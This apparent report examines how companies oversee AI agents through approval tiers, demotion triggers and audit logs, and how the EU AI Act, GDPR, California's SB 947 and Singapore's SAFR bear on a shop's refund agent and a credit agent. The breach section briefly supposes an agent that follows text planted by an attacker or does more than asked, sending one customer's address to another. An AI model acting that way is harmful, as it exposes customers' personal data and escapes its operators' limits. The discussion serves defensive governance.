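*Soei* (2026), a proposal for programming agents, similarly withdraws autonomy when replayed tests or live results pass a threshold, for example after a model upgrade. But a trigger works only if somebody is still collecting the evidence. If the shop promoted small refunds and kept reviewing a random 10%, a clerk would check two of the 20 each day. If the harmful share then rose to 5% and the clerk recognised 80% of the harmful refunds they checked, they would take about 12 days on average to catch the first one. By then the shop would have lost around €600, which it can afford. The same delay would be unacceptable for an action that can expose customers' data.

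The agent's authority may also need to change when conditions change, even if the agent stays the same. In Shajari's example, a company tests a trading agent under normal market conditions, then a severe disruption makes the results irrelevant. For the shop, the disruption could be a carrier strike that makes every tracking scan unreliable.

A demotion must also apply to actions that are already waiting. Shajari describes a trading order that enters a queue under one set of limits and is due to execute after the limits have tightened. Shajari's system numbers each version of the agent's authority, rejects orders that carry an old number and requires a new decision. It has run only in simulated trading so far, but the shop could use the same check for refunds that it holds overnight. If the shop demotes the agent at 10 p.m., the payment program should return that day's unreviewed refunds to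 a clerk instead of paying them in the morning.

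## What law and official guidance require

So far, the shop has chosen to have a clerk approve an action when doing so prevents more harm than it costs. For some decisions, the law removes that choice. A binding duty applies even if complying costs more than it saves, but a company can depart from official guidance if it has a good reason.

A company should rule out every option that the law forbids, then use the calculation to choose among the rest, rather than add the fine to *L*. California's new law on dismissals carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. If a manager needed ten hours to do the check it requires, at an assumed $80 an hour, the check would cost $800, and a company that counted only the penalty would find it cheaper to break the law. The law sets only a minimum, so the shop can still add reviews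 where they save more than they cost.

Many of the legal duties specific to AI don't apply yet. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the rules for uses listed in Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

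| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law | Binding since May 2018 |
| AI Act, transparency duties (Article 50) | Binding since 2 August 2026, with a later date for some older systems |
| AI Act, high-risk uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | Binding from 2 August 2028 |
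| California's SB 947, on discipline and dismissal | Enacted, with duties from 1 July 2027 |
| Singapore's frameworks for agents | Voluntary |
| Guidance on agents from US and other national security agencies | Voluntary for private companies |

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent counts as an AI system like any other, and that the duties that apply depend on its field, its actions and whose rights they affect. The paper advises providers to start with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The shop's inventory already covers most of this, but has no column for the people each action affects.

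Article 14, on human oversight, applies only to high-risk systems. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), human involvement doesn't affect the classification because it doesn't change what the system is for. A company therefore can't avoid high-risk status by adding an approval step. The draft was open for comment, so details may differ in the final version.

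The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
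- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar

Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but a person does not have to approve every action. The Article requires prior approval in one case, remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Because the legislators wrote this rule for one use, it is hard to argue that it applies to all others.

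For some actions, though, approval may be the only practical way to comply. If an agent makes high-risk decisions that nobody can undo, the power to override them is of little use unless a person reviews them before they take effect. An overseer can reverse a score in a database, for example, but cannot take back a rejection email that an applicant has already read.

The AI Act's reference to automation bias, a psychological concept, is unusual in a statute. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for reducing this bias between providers and deployers. Article 14 addresses the provider, who controls the review screen, but the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer gets per hour. A provider might also try to comply by putting a warning on the screen, but experiments on reviewers give little reason to expect this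 to help.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A reviewer who loses a bonus for each refusal arguably lacks that authority. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about them.

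### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

The GDPR already applies, whether or not an AI system is high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company relying on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 22 can therefore allow an automated decision if a person is available to intervene afterwards.

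A company can't escape the Article by having a clerk confirm whatever the software decides. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities explain that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The EU's Court of Justice went further in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, which concerned a German credit agency, and held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan.

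The law doesn't set a minimum number of errors that a reviewer has to catch. If a loan officer confirms 400 decisions in an eight-hour day, each one gets 72 seconds. That is too short to read an applicant's file, so a regulator could fairly treat the decisions as solely automated. Planted test cases would be better evidence of whether the officer catches errors than the share of decisions the officer changes.

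Article 22 also protects a customer whose refund the agent wrongly refuses. The shop's calculation left this customer out, because it counted only the refunds the agent might wrongly pay. A wrongly refused refund costs the shop nothing immediately, so the shop has no reason under this formula to review refusals, even though an honest customer would want a person to check them.

### When an agent discloses personal data

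If the shop's agent sends Anna's address to Ben, the shop has a personal data breach under the GDPR. The definition includes accidental disclosure, so the shop has the same duties whether the agent followed text planted by an attacker or did more than it was asked to do. Those duties also apply if a clerk approved the email.

The shop decides why and how it uses customers' data, which makes it the "controller" and gives it these duties:

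1. It records the breach, however small.
2. It notifies the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.
3. It tells the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high.

If Ben is a stranger who deletes the email, the shop may only have to keep a record. But if Ben is a former partner Anna is hiding from, the shop has to warn her at once. The shop can't tell from the email's text which case it is dealing with, so a clerk has to find out who received the data. The model provider is usually a "processor", which handles data on the shop's behalf and must report breaches on its own side to the shop.

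The 72 hours start when the shop becomes aware of the breach, but not knowing about it is a poor defence because the GDPR separately requires appropriate security. A shop that never reads its log of sent files could miss a leak for months, as happened in several of the 2026 incidents. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches. Until such a change takes effect, the shop should plan for 72 hours.

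### Dismissals in California

California's governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) lists it as Chapter 859 of that year's statutes. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies on the system "primarily", a person must corroborate the result with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer can't use a result that this person can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

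This is stricter than approval, because a manager under SB 947 has to find support for the dismissal, while a clerk can approve a refund after finding nothing wrong with it. The employer must also give the employee a separate written notice that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the output. Once someone shows that an employer used such a system for the decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

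The statute doesn't define "primarily", according to the National Law Review. This is its weak point, because an employer could claim that a score was only one factor among several. The law is also narrower than the bill the governor vetoed in 2025, which would have extended to hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

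A California shop's own safety measures could bring it under this law. For example, its software might score clerks on how many planted test cases they caught. Before the shop could dismiss a clerk for having the lowest score, a manager would have to corroborate that score, perhaps by checking whether the clerk's screen had shown the evidence needed to spot the errors.

### Singapore's frameworks for agents

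IMDA's framework for agentic AI is voluntary. It recommends that organisations define the points at which a person must approve an agent's action, but lets them choose most of those points.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a more technical framework on 3 July 2026, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which it developed with financial companies. Banks are not required to follow SAFR. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, and that it doesn't indicate what future rules will contain.

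SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Fintech News Singapore describes four components. The first identifies the agent, and the second stores the institution's controls. The third, a "disposition engine", approves the action, rejects it, sends it to a person, or lets it proceed but flags it for monitoring. The fourth, an audit log, records the proposed action, the rules applied and the outcome in a form that reveals tampering. The engine's four outcomes correspond closely to the shop's tiers, except that SAFR has rejection where the shop has actions reserved for a person.

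Institutions can install the checkpoint by having the agent produce a record before each action it proposes, or by having a gateway intercept the agent's outgoing requests. The gateway seems safer because it doesn't rely on the agent, which may be faulty or manipulated, to report what it is about to do.

Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that companies have applied SAFR to payments, wealth management and client engagement. These reports show that companies can build the checkpoint, but not how much harm it prevents. MAS has also drafted broader guidelines on managing AI risk, which it still called "proposed" in March 2026, according to a release carried by Mondo Visione.

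### Security guidance from NIST and the cyber agencies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. In August 2025 it proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026 it asked the public how to secure agents that can change outside systems. Neither step created a duty for private companies, but a customer can require them by contract to follow NIST's controls.

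The most specific official advice still comes from the national cyber agencies, which call for human approval of high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions. This advice can conflict with the shop's calculation, under which refunds of up to €99 go through unreviewed even though customers may not return the money. The shop can reasonably depart from the advice here because its caps keep the impact low. It should record that reason, since a court or an insurer may later ask why it chose less supervision than the agencies advised.

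### The rules applied to two agents

The shop's agent is not high-risk. Nannini and colleagues list transparency under Article 50 and the GDPR as the main rules for a customer-service agent. Under Article 50, the provider must make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. The shop would probably be the provider if it built the agent. No rule requires a clerk to approve each reply or refund.

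Article 22 will rarely apply to a €40 refund. It is more likely to cover a refusal to repay €700 or a decision to close a customer's account, especially if the customer had a legal right to the money. The shop's clerks already approve every reply that doesn't follow a template, so the shop only has to leave refusals out of the templates to have a person approve each one.

The classification would change if the shop sold goods on credit and let the agent decide who qualified. Annex III covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* include a system whose score only supports a person's decision on a consumer loan. The same examples exclude a system that explains the application form or handles complaints about a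 refused loan, unless it also assesses creditworthiness.

A lender's credit agent therefore has to meet Articles 14 and 26 from 2 December 2027, but it needs human involvement well before then. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of the decisions Article 22 addresses. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, adds a right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The applicant can ask for an explanation, respond to it and have the lender review the decision.

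| | Shop's support agent | Consumer credit agent |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk under the AI Act? | No | Yes, with duties from 2 December 2027 |
| Does GDPR Article 22 apply? | Rarely | Yes, if no person is meaningfully involved |
| Must a person approve every decision? | No | Not always, but applicants can demand human review |
| Do the GDPR's breach duties apply? | Yes | Yes |

The lender could easily lose money on these reviews. Assume that 5% of refusals are wrong, that each wrong refusal costs the lender €200 in lost profit, and that a review takes €15 worth of staff time and corrects 60% of wrong refusals. A review then saves the lender €6 on average, which is less than it costs. An applicant who loses a home because of a wrong refusal bears a much larger loss, and can demand the review regardless of what it costs the lender.

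The simplest lawful arrangement is probably for the agent to collect documents and approve clear cases, while a loan officer decides every application the agent would refuse. The officer needs the full file and enough time to read it. An officer is still needed when a fraud filter flags an application. The filter may be exempt from the high-risk category, but Article 22 can still apply if its warning automatically leads to a refusal.

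### Who answers for an approved action

If a clerk approves an email that contains another customer's invoice, the shop is responsible to the customer whose invoice it was. The shop remains the controller under the GDPR, and an employee's approval doesn't transfer that role. It is harder to decide how the shop, its clerk and its suppliers should share the blame among themselves.

Bahidika proposes dividing responsibility in proportion to control. The developer would answer for foreseeable faults in the model, the deployer for how it set the agent up, and the user for the goals they gave it. Responsibility for failures nobody could have foreseen would fall to whoever can best insure against them, usually the deployer. Suppose a shop's agent misreads a request and pays a refund that wasn't due. Most of the responsibility would lie with the shop, because it chose the refund threshold. The developer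 would bear some, because misreading ambiguous language is a known weakness, and the customer would bear none.

This is an ethical proposal, not a statement of current law, and it gives no separate share to a clerk who approves an action. Under the same principle, the clerk's share would depend on how much control they had. A clerk who had the invoice on screen and ten minutes to read it would have a lot of control, while one who saw only a file number and had 200 requests waiting would have almost none.

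Companies may blame the second clerk anyway. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation and society, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its makers much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Melanie Fink, a legal scholar, is similarly concerned that a person overseeing an AI system under the AI Act may become a "liability sponge".

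The concern is serious because people miss so many bad requests. If 200 approvals a day make errors almost certain, the manager who set that workload has more control over the outcome than the clerk does. An approval step can also make the company less careful, because a company that can blame the approver has less reason to fix the agent.

But removing the approver wouldn't solve this. When nobody is named as the decision-maker, each party can blame another, and the customer may never learn the reason for the decision. A named approver can explain the decision and change it. Pan, the MongoDB executive who wants oversight measured, accepts in The Business Times that a checkpoint may be needed for accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes. He adds that the bank should be able to say which risk the checkpoint controls.

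That reply works only if the approver has real authority. Article 26 will require this for high-risk systems, and the shop can adopt the same standard voluntarily. The clerk should be responsible for approving a refund despite clear evidence against it on the screen, but the manager should be responsible if the evidence was missing, the queue was too long or the clerk would have been penalized for refusing.

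To tell these cases apart, the shop needs a log of each approval that records what the clerk saw, how long the request was open, how many other requests were waiting and who set the tier. If the log stored only the clerk's name and the word "approved", the clerk would look responsible every time.
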